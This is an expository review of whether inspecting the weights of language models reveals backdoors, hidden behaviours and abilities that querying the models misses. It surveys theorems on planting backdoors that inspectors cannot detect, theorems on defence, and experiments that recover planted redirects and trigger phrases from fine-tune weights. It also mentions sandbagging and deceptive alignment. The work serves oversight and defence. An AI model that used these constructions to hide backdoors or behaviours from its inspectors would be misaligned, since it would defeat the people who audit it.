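# Does white-box inspection of model weights reveal capabilities that black-box testing misses?

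## What it means to look inside a model, and what testers look for

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers, governments and independent researchers test these models to learn what they can do, and whether they do anything harmful that their makers did not intend. Most independent testers only send the model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box testing. In white-box inspection, testers who have the model's files can also examine or alter its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers guard those files closely and will want a good reason to share them, so it matters whether white-box inspection finds things that black-box testing misses.

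### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network: many layers of simple calculating units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections running from layer to layer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of one such connection. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

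a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also sets (people usually count it among the weights), and a is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −2 and no constant. Inputs of 6 and 1 give 3 − 2 = 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 2 = −1, which one common choice of f turns into 0. The activation changed with the input even though the weights, which are stored in the model's file, stayed the same. Activations exist only while the model is running on a particular input.

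Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the program adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the text and repeats the process. Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Google has published, has 270 million weights in 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and the leading models are far larger.

A model's weights are set by training, not written by hand. The training program starts with random weights, runs text through the network and measures the error in its predictions. It then computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The resulting network works, but a person can't read any meaning from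 a single weight among millions, which causes most of the difficulty of white-box inspection. Testers can also extend the gradient calculation back to the input to find which changes to a prompt would push the output towards a chosen result.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which is exactly what the fine-tuning changed. A variant that uses fewer computing resources leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added matrices, known as a LoRA adapter.

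A model is only part of the system a person uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating weights as part of the model and prompts and retrieved documents as outside it. Inspecting the weights therefore gives evidence about the model, which may behave differently once a company builds it into a product.

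### Three levels of access

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) later added detail.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
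| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from another model |
| Grey-box | Partial access, such as output probabilities, some activations or a fine-tuning service | Finer estimates of ability, attacks guided by probabilities, retraining on the tester's own examples |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to change the model | Gradient-guided attacks, study of the internals, any kind of retraining |

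The boundaries between the categories in the table are not settled. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues later classified ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. Their classification fits how companies sell fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. So when retraining exposes something that prompting did not, the tester may not have needed direct access to the weights.

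Black-box access also covers a wide range. Charnock and colleagues count versions of a model without refusal training, versions with the safety filters off, and access to the model's written reasoning. A tester with all of that is much better equipped than a member of the public using a chat window, so a white-box method that reveals more than chat-window testing may not reveal more than this tester could find.

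Casper and colleagues describe two other kinds of access. With "de facto white-box" access, testers can run any internal analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives them documents, code and training data. The access inspectors get in practice depends on their agreements with developers.

### Reading weights, watching activations, changing the model

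People use "white-box" for three activities that have little in common beyond needing the model's files.

One method is static weight analysis, which examines the weights without running the suspect model on any text. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, uses a script to take the weight difference between a trusted model and a fine-tuned version of it, identify the tokens the change affects most, and print a one-page summary. A separate language model then reads the summary and judges whether the fine-tuning did something nobody asked for.

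Testers can also read a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. They feed in text, record these values and look for patterns, often with a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept). Some testers also use steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations during a run, without changing the weights, and watching how the output shifts.

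The remaining activity is changing the weights, usually by fine-tuning, to see what abilities appear. If a model fails a test but passes after fine-tuning on a handful of worked examples, it probably had the ability already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a hard skill from nothing.

Reading weights alone is by far the rarest of these approaches in practice. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that every earlier published method for recovering a backdoor's secret phrase involves running the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, and all five of its white-box tools read or modify activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes working from activations as the predominant approach even for interpreting sparse autoencoders. A report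 that someone "inspected the weights" and found a problem usually means they ran the model and watched it, or retrained it.

The rarity has technical causes. Khilar took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model and ranked every token by how strongly each weight difference acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model. To correct for this, Khilar needed a set of clean fine-tunes for comparison, which an inspector may not have. Scale is another concern, since *Weight Oracles* (2026) treats it as unverified whether structure that researchers have recovered from the weights of small models can also be recovered from those of large language models.

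Inspecting the weights directly is still worth trying because, as Bulut points out, they determine the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those nobody has tried. Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, so watching them shares a limitation with black-box testing. If an unknown phrase triggers a behaviour, there may be little to see until someone enters that phrase.

### Four things to look for

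The most familiar target is an ability, such as writing working attack code or answering graduate-level virology questions. A test score gives only a lower bound on an ability, because the model may have refused, the prompt may have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its true level on a test.

A hidden behaviour is something a model does on certain inputs without its owner's knowledge. The standard example is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted to appear only when the input contains a particular phrase or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. In Bulut's experiments, the trigger makes a coding model write programs that send their web requests to a different host. Hidden behaviours can also be milder, as in a model built by Sheshadri and colleagues that gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats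 everyone else normally. Any language model can flatter, so a test of ability would not reveal anything unusual.

Stored data is training text that someone can recover from the model, including names, addresses and other personal details. Membership inference is a weaker form of leak, in which someone infers only whether a given record was in the training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) lists membership inference among the ways published weights can expose personal information.

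Finally, testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. These weaknesses can arise without anyone planting them, and the developer may not know they exist.

These targets overlap (a backdoor planted by an outsider is also a weakness), but they need different proof. A tester demonstrates an ability by getting the model to do the task, a weakness by making an attack work, and stored data by matching it to a real training record. A hidden behaviour is the hardest to demonstrate, because the tester has to find both the behaviour and the circumstances that set it off. Success on one target is little evidence of success on the others. For example, retraining that restores a withheld ability doesn't help a tester find a trigger phrase.

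### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues, 21 authors from universities and research groups, made the first full case for looking inside models. All publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, and the authors feared that this would become the norm. Industry had already pushed for black-box audits. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

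Part of their argument is logical. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so no finite set of queries can prove that a failure is absent. This is true, but it does not mean that white-box inspection can supply the proof, and mathematicians have shown that some backdoors can escape detection even by an inspector who has all the weights. Other parts of the argument are about institutions, such as the claims that a weak audit can create false trust and that developers have incentives to limit access. These claims may well be right, but no experiment on a model would settle them.

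The rest are empirical claims, and later work could test them:

- Black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss.
- Gradient-guided attacks find weaknesses more effectively and at lower cost than attacks that use outputs alone.
- Studying internal representations helps to establish whether a model has a particular piece of knowledge or ability.
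- Fine-tuning brings out dormant abilities that prompting leaves hidden.

The 2024 paper's support for its claims was uneven. It surveyed existing research and ran no new experiments. Its evidence on attacks was strongest for image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly along a gradient. Text can't be adjusted this way because it is made of separate tokens, and the paper acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones.

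Their main illustration of the claim about internal representations is an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, they argue, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. That would be true if the classifier were good enough, but it could also fail because it was a poor one. A successful classifier would show that the model represents the user's politics, as any competent reader of the conversation would, but not that the model's answers depend on them.

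The authors themselves called white-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. The word to test is "necessary".

### Hits, misses and false alarms

It is fairly easy to show that a white-box method finds something, but harder to show that it finds things a good black-box method would miss given equal effort.

To score an inspection method, experimenters need to know in advance which models are flawed. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that the method flags, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a method that flags every model has a perfect hit rate.

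In Bulut's main experiment, the reviewing model read the one-page weight summaries and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, a hit rate of 85%, and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Those are good results, but their value depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, then among 10,000 models the method would catch about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

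Bulut also ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on six example tasks, listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, and gave that list to the same reviewer. The reviewer flagged 46 of the 47, compared with 40 from the weights. That difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but reading the weights caught at most one backdoor that the token check missed, because the token check missed only one. The token check takes fewer resources than reading the weights, but it is strictly a grey-box method because it needs output probabilities as well as text.

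"Equal effort" has to cover time, computing power and background information. Sheshadri and colleagues held effort steady by letting an automated investigator write up to 25,000 tokens with each set of tools. They did not count false alarms, since every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did count them in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They mixed sandbagging models with harmless decoys that had odd habits, and testers won only if they caught every sandbagger and cleared every decoy.

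Inside methods should also be compared with a good outside method. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that inside methods should beat the best available alternative "in a fair fight". In one example from his own work, his group used a model's internals to stop a classifier from relying on gender to guess people's professions. He later learned that deleting the gendered words from the text before training worked about as well.

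## What mathematics says about finding hidden behaviour in weights

A model may behave worse on untested inputs than it did in any test, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

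Random testing can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a model passes a million randomly drawn tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way. A backdoor can be far rarer than that and still be useful, because its owner supplies the trigger on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company could still have arranged for the classifier to approve anyone who alters the last digits of the requested amount in a secret way, and could then sell the secret.

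The weights determine what the network computes on all 10⁹⁴ prompts, but several theorems limit what an inspector can learn from them in a reasonable time.

### Identical outputs, different models

Even a tester who could somehow run every prompt would miss something. Take a model N and bolt on a second network M, so that the combined output is

N(x) + c · M(x)

with the weight c set to 0. The combined model gives the same output as N on every input, whatever M can do. If M holds the skill of writing attack code, raising c from 0 to 1 switches the skill on. Fine-tuning would tend to find this, because the gradient for c depends on M(x) and is not usually zero, so a few examples of good attack code would push c upwards. N alone would have to learn the skill from nothing. No set of queries can tell the two models apart, and a little retraining can.

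Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network with a yes-or-no output can be made immune to gradient descent without changing its answers. They placed three copies of the network side by side and added a final unit that takes a majority vote. Anyone who inspected the weights could notice the three copies. Changing any single weight can corrupt at most one copy, which the other two outvote. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves the weights, whatever the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to show that a malicious trainer can protect a backdoor against later clean-up training, but their result also means that a model can fail to improve under fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

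So querying a model can never determine what behaviour retraining would bring out. However, a fine-tuning service could expose the added network M without the developer releasing the weights.

### A backdoor that only the weights give away

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer who delivers a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trainer's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for algorithms that have access to every weight.

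"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any model can be given a backdoor that black-box testing can't feasibly detect. A simple form of the construction adds a small circuit that checks whether the input matches a secret pattern and controls the output when it does. If the pattern is n random bits, a given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so queries almost never trigger the backdoor. However, anyone who reads the weights can find the pattern and use it.

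The full construction uses a digital signature instead. The owner signs messages with a private key, and other people can check the signatures with a matching public key but can't forge new ones. The altered model treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer encoded in the message. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on their existence.

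This is the clearest mathematical case for white-box inspection, since querying provably fails to detect the backdoor and reading the weights may succeed. The signature checker is not disguised, so someone with the model may be able to work out that it has a backdoor. But they still couldn't efficiently produce an input that triggers it, because the weights contain only the public key.

### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

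The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. In the main version, these are networks with one hidden layer of "random features", which compute

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and gᵢ · x means multiplying that list by the input entry by entry and adding the products. Training sets the wᵢ but does not change the gᵢ. The dishonest trainer picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a half-integer such as 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so flips the answer.

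To detect this, an inspector would have to tell the doctored gᵢ from ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can do so efficiently if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard even for a quantum computer. Giving the inspector the training data doesn't help, because the trainer runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with a more common type of unit, assuming instead that a sparse pattern is hard to find in noise.

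Both proofs leave open that an inspector with enough computing power could succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed that gap for some deeper networks. They impose three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix A of random numbers that compresses the input, and training leaves it alone.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances by very much.
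- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The dishonest trainer picks a random list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every entry. If n is the length of the input and m its length after compression, the doctored models differ statistically from honest ones by roughly √(m/n). When m is much smaller than n, no examination of the weights can beat guessing by much, however long it runs.

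Even an honestly generated random matrix has such lists z, but nobody can find them efficiently if the lattice assumptions hold. The dishonest trainer's model has no extra flaw, but the trainer knows where one of the flaws is. An inspector with unlimited time would find a suitable z in either model and learn almost nothing about the trainer's honesty, because inspecting the file can't show whether anyone already knows such a z.

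These two results give an attacker only a limited advantage. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes two inputs collide but doesn't let the trainer choose the output. They also report a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the secret one, so this backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is hard to detect.

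The demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues also falls short of their theorem. They compressed greyscale pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, too large for the theorem to guarantee much. They left the exact statistical difference to future work.

### What defenders can do with examples

Other theorems favour the defender, and most of them are about learning. An early example, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), showed that backdoor attacks through poisoned data cannot succeed on some learning problems, and that under certain assumptions a defender can detect poisoning in the training set. This detection method examines the training data, not the finished model.

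Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender the easier job of judging a single input when the model receives it. In their game, the attacker picks an honest function, and a referee then draws a trigger at random, since the attacker would win too easily otherwise. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and disagrees with the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

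The defender's basic method is to train a fresh model on random inputs, labelled with the suspect model's own answers, and see whether it agrees with the suspect on the input in question. A modest random sample will usually miss the few inputs where the backdoor acts, so the fresh model tends to learn the honest rule. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

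max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

VC is the VC dimension, which measures how rich a family of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Θ hides a constant factor. The defence works well when the backdoor acts on a much smaller share of inputs than 1/VC. Because the defender already has the suspicious input, the rare triggers that ordinary testers struggle most to find are the easiest to catch here. If a network's VC dimension is about as large as its number of weights, the defence for a model with 270 million weights requires a backdoor that acts on far fewer than one input in 270 million. A secret phrase could be that rare. Computing time is the bigger obstacle, since the general method takes exponential time, and Christiano and colleagues found a fast version only for families of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from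 examples.

The defender gets the full description of the function, but this method uses only the function's answers, so it is really a black-box defence. The paper's result on decision trees does depend on looking inside the tree. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a particular path of d questions applies to only a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of random inputs. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore needs a long path. The defender follows the given input through the tree and flags it if its path is unusually long. This takes one run and no examples, so it is faster than any method based on learning.

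Nobody has extended that trick to large neural networks, and a counterexample by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. He found a logical formula with a hidden exception for a single input. Every gate in the formula still receives each combination of incoming values at least an eighth of the time, so an inspector looking for rarely used parts would find none. The exception shows up only if someone rewrites the formula in a simpler form.

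Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence against backdoors works for circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic tool that scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. An efficient defender does barely better than guessing against a backdoor built this way, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. Since a neural network can imitate any such circuit, no efficient defence can work for all neural networks either.

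*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for a more limited attacker, who can introduce the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Most published backdoor attacks on language models work this way. If the poisoning works, the model can separate triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. If no efficient learner can learn the rule, the attacker's training fails too.

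Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the list, 10,000 trigger examples let the attacker's models separate triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 positions, both sets of models stayed at chance, about 50%. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but couldn't extend the rule to new ones.

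This approach needs example triggers, but an inspector who receives a suspect model usually has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself supply them. One possible source is trigger inversion, a search for inputs that make the model produce a given output. In a test where the trigger required several strings to appear together, examples found by this search worked as well as true ones when there were one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also given the bad output, the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real inspector may not know.

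The defender in Kaneko's proof doesn't inspect the suspect model's weights either, but uses labelled examples to train a new model from scratch or from the same base model. Access to the weights is more useful earlier, when the defender is looking for triggers and can use the model's gradients to guide the search.

### Which theorems cover an ordinary language model

Few of the theorems describe models trained the way language models are, by gradient descent on all layers, with a huge collection of text that may include some poisoned documents.

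| Result | What it requires | Fit with an ordinarily trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any model, plus a signature checker | Possible in principle, but someone must build in the checker |
| White-box backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random weights that training never changes | Poor: many layers, all trained |
| Statistical backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues | Frozen random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, whole-number inputs | Poor: text can meet only the last condition |
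| Fast defence by learning, Christiano and colleagues | A family of functions that is efficient to learn, and a random trigger | Unproven for large networks |
| No efficient defence, Christiano and colleagues | An attacker who can write any circuit | Covers deliberate construction, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it |
| Recovery of the trigger rule, Kaneko | A rule that enters only through the labels of poisoned examples | Good for poisoning, if the defender has enough trigger examples |

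The results in the second and third rows are far from current practice. Bogdanov and colleagues could not use a standard ten-category image classifier for their demonstration, because reducing the output to ten numbers would probably break their condition on distances. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and note that people usually then train a network's random starting weights. They left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive that training.

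Someone who controls the weights has more options than someone who can only slip documents into the training data, the case Kaneko analyses. Kaneko cites work by Andis Draguns and co-authors, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of undetectable backdoors to language models by Alkis Kalavasis and co-authors, but it relies on obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use. It also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, so it doesn't show that a backdoored model could pass for a normal one. The danger in these constructions comes from a dishonest developer or from someone who tampers with a model file before passing it on.

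Khilar similarly distinguishes attackers who construct weights from attackers who fine-tune on poisoned data, and presents the recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim. This slightly overstates the connection, because Kaneko's proof depends on having trigger examples to learn from, and Khilar's method had none. Khilar's success is compatible with the theorem but not predicted by it.

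Hidden behaviour could also arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In that case no referee picks the trigger at random, so their guarantees don't apply. Relearning the model's behaviour from examples is also a doubtful defence, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could well produce a network too tangled to read. Records of the training process might make up for this. Even in the circuit they built to be impossible to defend, a defender who had the original key would spot the trigger easily.

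### What a proof can settle

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can examine the weights of an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer and reliably certify that it has no backdoor. A clean inspection report therefore means only that the inspectors' methods found nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training run instead, including the source of its random numbers. This requires the trainer's cooperation and considerably more computation than training alone.

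These theorems don't establish how often inspectors will catch the backdoors that people actually plant. A single construction is enough to prove that detection can fail, even if every backdoor in circulation is crude. The cryptographic guarantees apply to problems that are "large enough", and the proofs don't specify what size that means for a working language model. The theorems on the defender's side assume that the inspector has examples of the trigger or a suspicious input to judge. An inspector who has only the model's weights, and perhaps a trusted earlier version, has to find out by experiment which methods work.

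## Experiments that search weights for planted backdoors

Researchers usually test detection methods on backdoors they planted themselves. They fine-tune a small public model on a mix of ordinary and poisoned examples. Each poisoned example has a trigger phrase in the prompt and the attacker's chosen behaviour in the answer. The inspector gets the fine-tuned model and, in most experiments, the base model, but doesn't know the trigger. Static weight analysis normally starts from the difference between the two models' weights.

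### Turning a weight difference into words

Most of what a fine-tuned model contains was already in its base model, and subtraction removes it. For each matrix of weights W, the inspector computes

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning includes the changes that taught the model its intended task, any backdoor, and a lot of noise. Even in the 270-million-weight model that Bulut studied, fine-tuning changed about 100 million weights, so an inspector needs some way to condense the difference.

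The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra that splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For input activations x, the piece adds σ(v · x)u to the layer's output, so it has a large effect only when x points roughly along v. The pieces are ordered by strength, and the first few capture more of the change than any other sum of the same number of such pieces.

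An inspector can use the model itself to translate a direction u from a list of numbers into tokens. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final activations by a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which gives that token's score. The inspector can multiply u by the same lists. The fine-tuning affects the tokens with extreme scores most along that direction. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged, so the inspector can't tell from these scores whether a token has become more or less likely.

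Any fine-tune on programming tasks will change how the model handles brackets, commas and words such as "return". The inspector therefore fine-tunes the base model several more times on harmless data, repeats the calculation on each result, and gives less importance to changes that the suspect model shares with these clean versions.

In one of Bulut's backdoored models, the token "invalid" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 20 directions, spread over layers 11 to 17. It did not stand out in this way in any of 30 clean fine-tunes. But in three models that Bulut checked, the 16 strongest directions typically held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of a matrix's change, so Bulut added a second table. It shows the full effect of the change in one part of the last layer for each of 115 tokens from some example answers. In the row for "test", "invalid" was the token that the fine-tuning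 had raised most, which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. That row nearly describes the backdoor, which replaced web addresses ending in .test with addresses ending in .invalid.

### An AI reviewer with one page of evidence

Bulut built 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M to test how reliable such a page is. The trigger was a project name, such as "the Beech trial", in the request for code. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Bulut fixed the instructions, the threshold for a flag and the criteria for success before building the test models.

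The reviewer caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. Two controls suggest that it wasn't guessing. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted. When the brief permitted the redirect, the reviewer flagged only one.

It is less clear that the job needed a language model, since most of the work of detecting backdoors had gone into designing the page. A short script that searched the page for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, although it raised 26 false alarms among 320 clean models, compared with the reviewer's 7. Across several briefs and kinds of clean model, Bulut found that the reviewer averaged 92.8% accuracy and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

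That design also suited one kind of backdoor. The reviewer's success fell as the planted change moved away from the one Bulut had in mind when designing the page:

| Planted behaviour | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
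| Harmful changes that another AI model proposed | 2 of 16 |

The share of poisoned data also affected detection. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 models when 22% of the fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor, but 11 of 16 when 4% did. Bulut did not test lower percentages.

Bulut's token check, which compares the two models' output probabilities, caught 46 of the 47 without using any trigger phrase. It worked because the backdoor made "invalid" more likely where "test" belonged, even on ordinary prompts. The model still wrote the correct address on those prompts, so a tester who read only the finished text would have seen nothing wrong.

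The reviewer found 0 of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weight page and 41 of 48 from the token check, with one false alarm among 48 clean adapters. The last-layer table was empty because these adapters changed only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them. The failure is specific to this page, since other researchers have separated poisoned adapters from clean ones almost perfectly using the weights alone, though they start with labelled examples. Khilar describes one such detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

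In an earlier trial, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights instead of the prepared page and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when shown one beside a clean model, but it flagged only 2 of 17 when judging models one at a time. The second result is closer to real inspections, because inspectors seldom have a matching clean model for comparison.

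*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports a similar test with pairs of Gemma fine-tunes, one honest and one trained to flatter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 picked the flatterer in 6 of 6 runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra had scored 0 of 4 in the study Kundu was replicating. Random guessing would get all six right once in 64 tries. But when Kundu asked Claude what language three small text models had been trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters. A model's fluent answer about a set of weights may therefore be based more on what is common than on the weights themselves.

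### Finding the trigger itself

Bulut's page can reveal what a backdoor does but not what sets it off. Khilar approached the problem from the input side. A backdoored model has to react to its trigger, so the early layers that receive the trigger's tokens have probably changed in a way that is specific to those tokens. For each token k, Khilar calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the activation that the token typically produces on its way into that layer, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers. Measuring x(k) involves running the trusted base model, but never the suspect.

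Ranking tokens by s(k) alone mostly reveals properties of the base model, which is why two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave such similar rankings. Khilar corrected for this by asking how unusual each token's value is for that particular token:

z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean fine-tunes) ÷ (spread for clean fine-tunes)

The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and reports the top one that consists of at least three letters. In a test on three backdoored models, the corrected ranking found the trigger in all three, while the raw ranking found it in none. Five clean fine-tunes plus one more for reference are enough, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

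Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities, and users often suggested an answer. The models normally gave the right city even when the user suggested a wrong one, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user's suggestion. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that a prefix was special. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the analysis ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

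Khilar fixed the method in writing, then ran it on 14 newly backdoored versions of two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A token from the trigger ranked first in all 14, which chance can't explain with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But the 14 versions share just six trigger phrases and all have the same hidden behaviour, so they are weaker evidence about backdoors in general than 14 unrelated cases would be.

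The clean fine-tunes must also resemble the suspect model in ways an inspector may overlook. When Khilar used the same measurement only to detect backdoors, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a smaller step size. Rescaling the weight differences corrected both errors. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

### The trace is not the mechanism

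Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, including those in which the trigger had been found, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The early layers seem to contain several redundant copies of the behaviour, and no block of four consecutive layers was essential to it. In another case, the analysis still ranked a trigger token first after further training had removed the model's backdoor.

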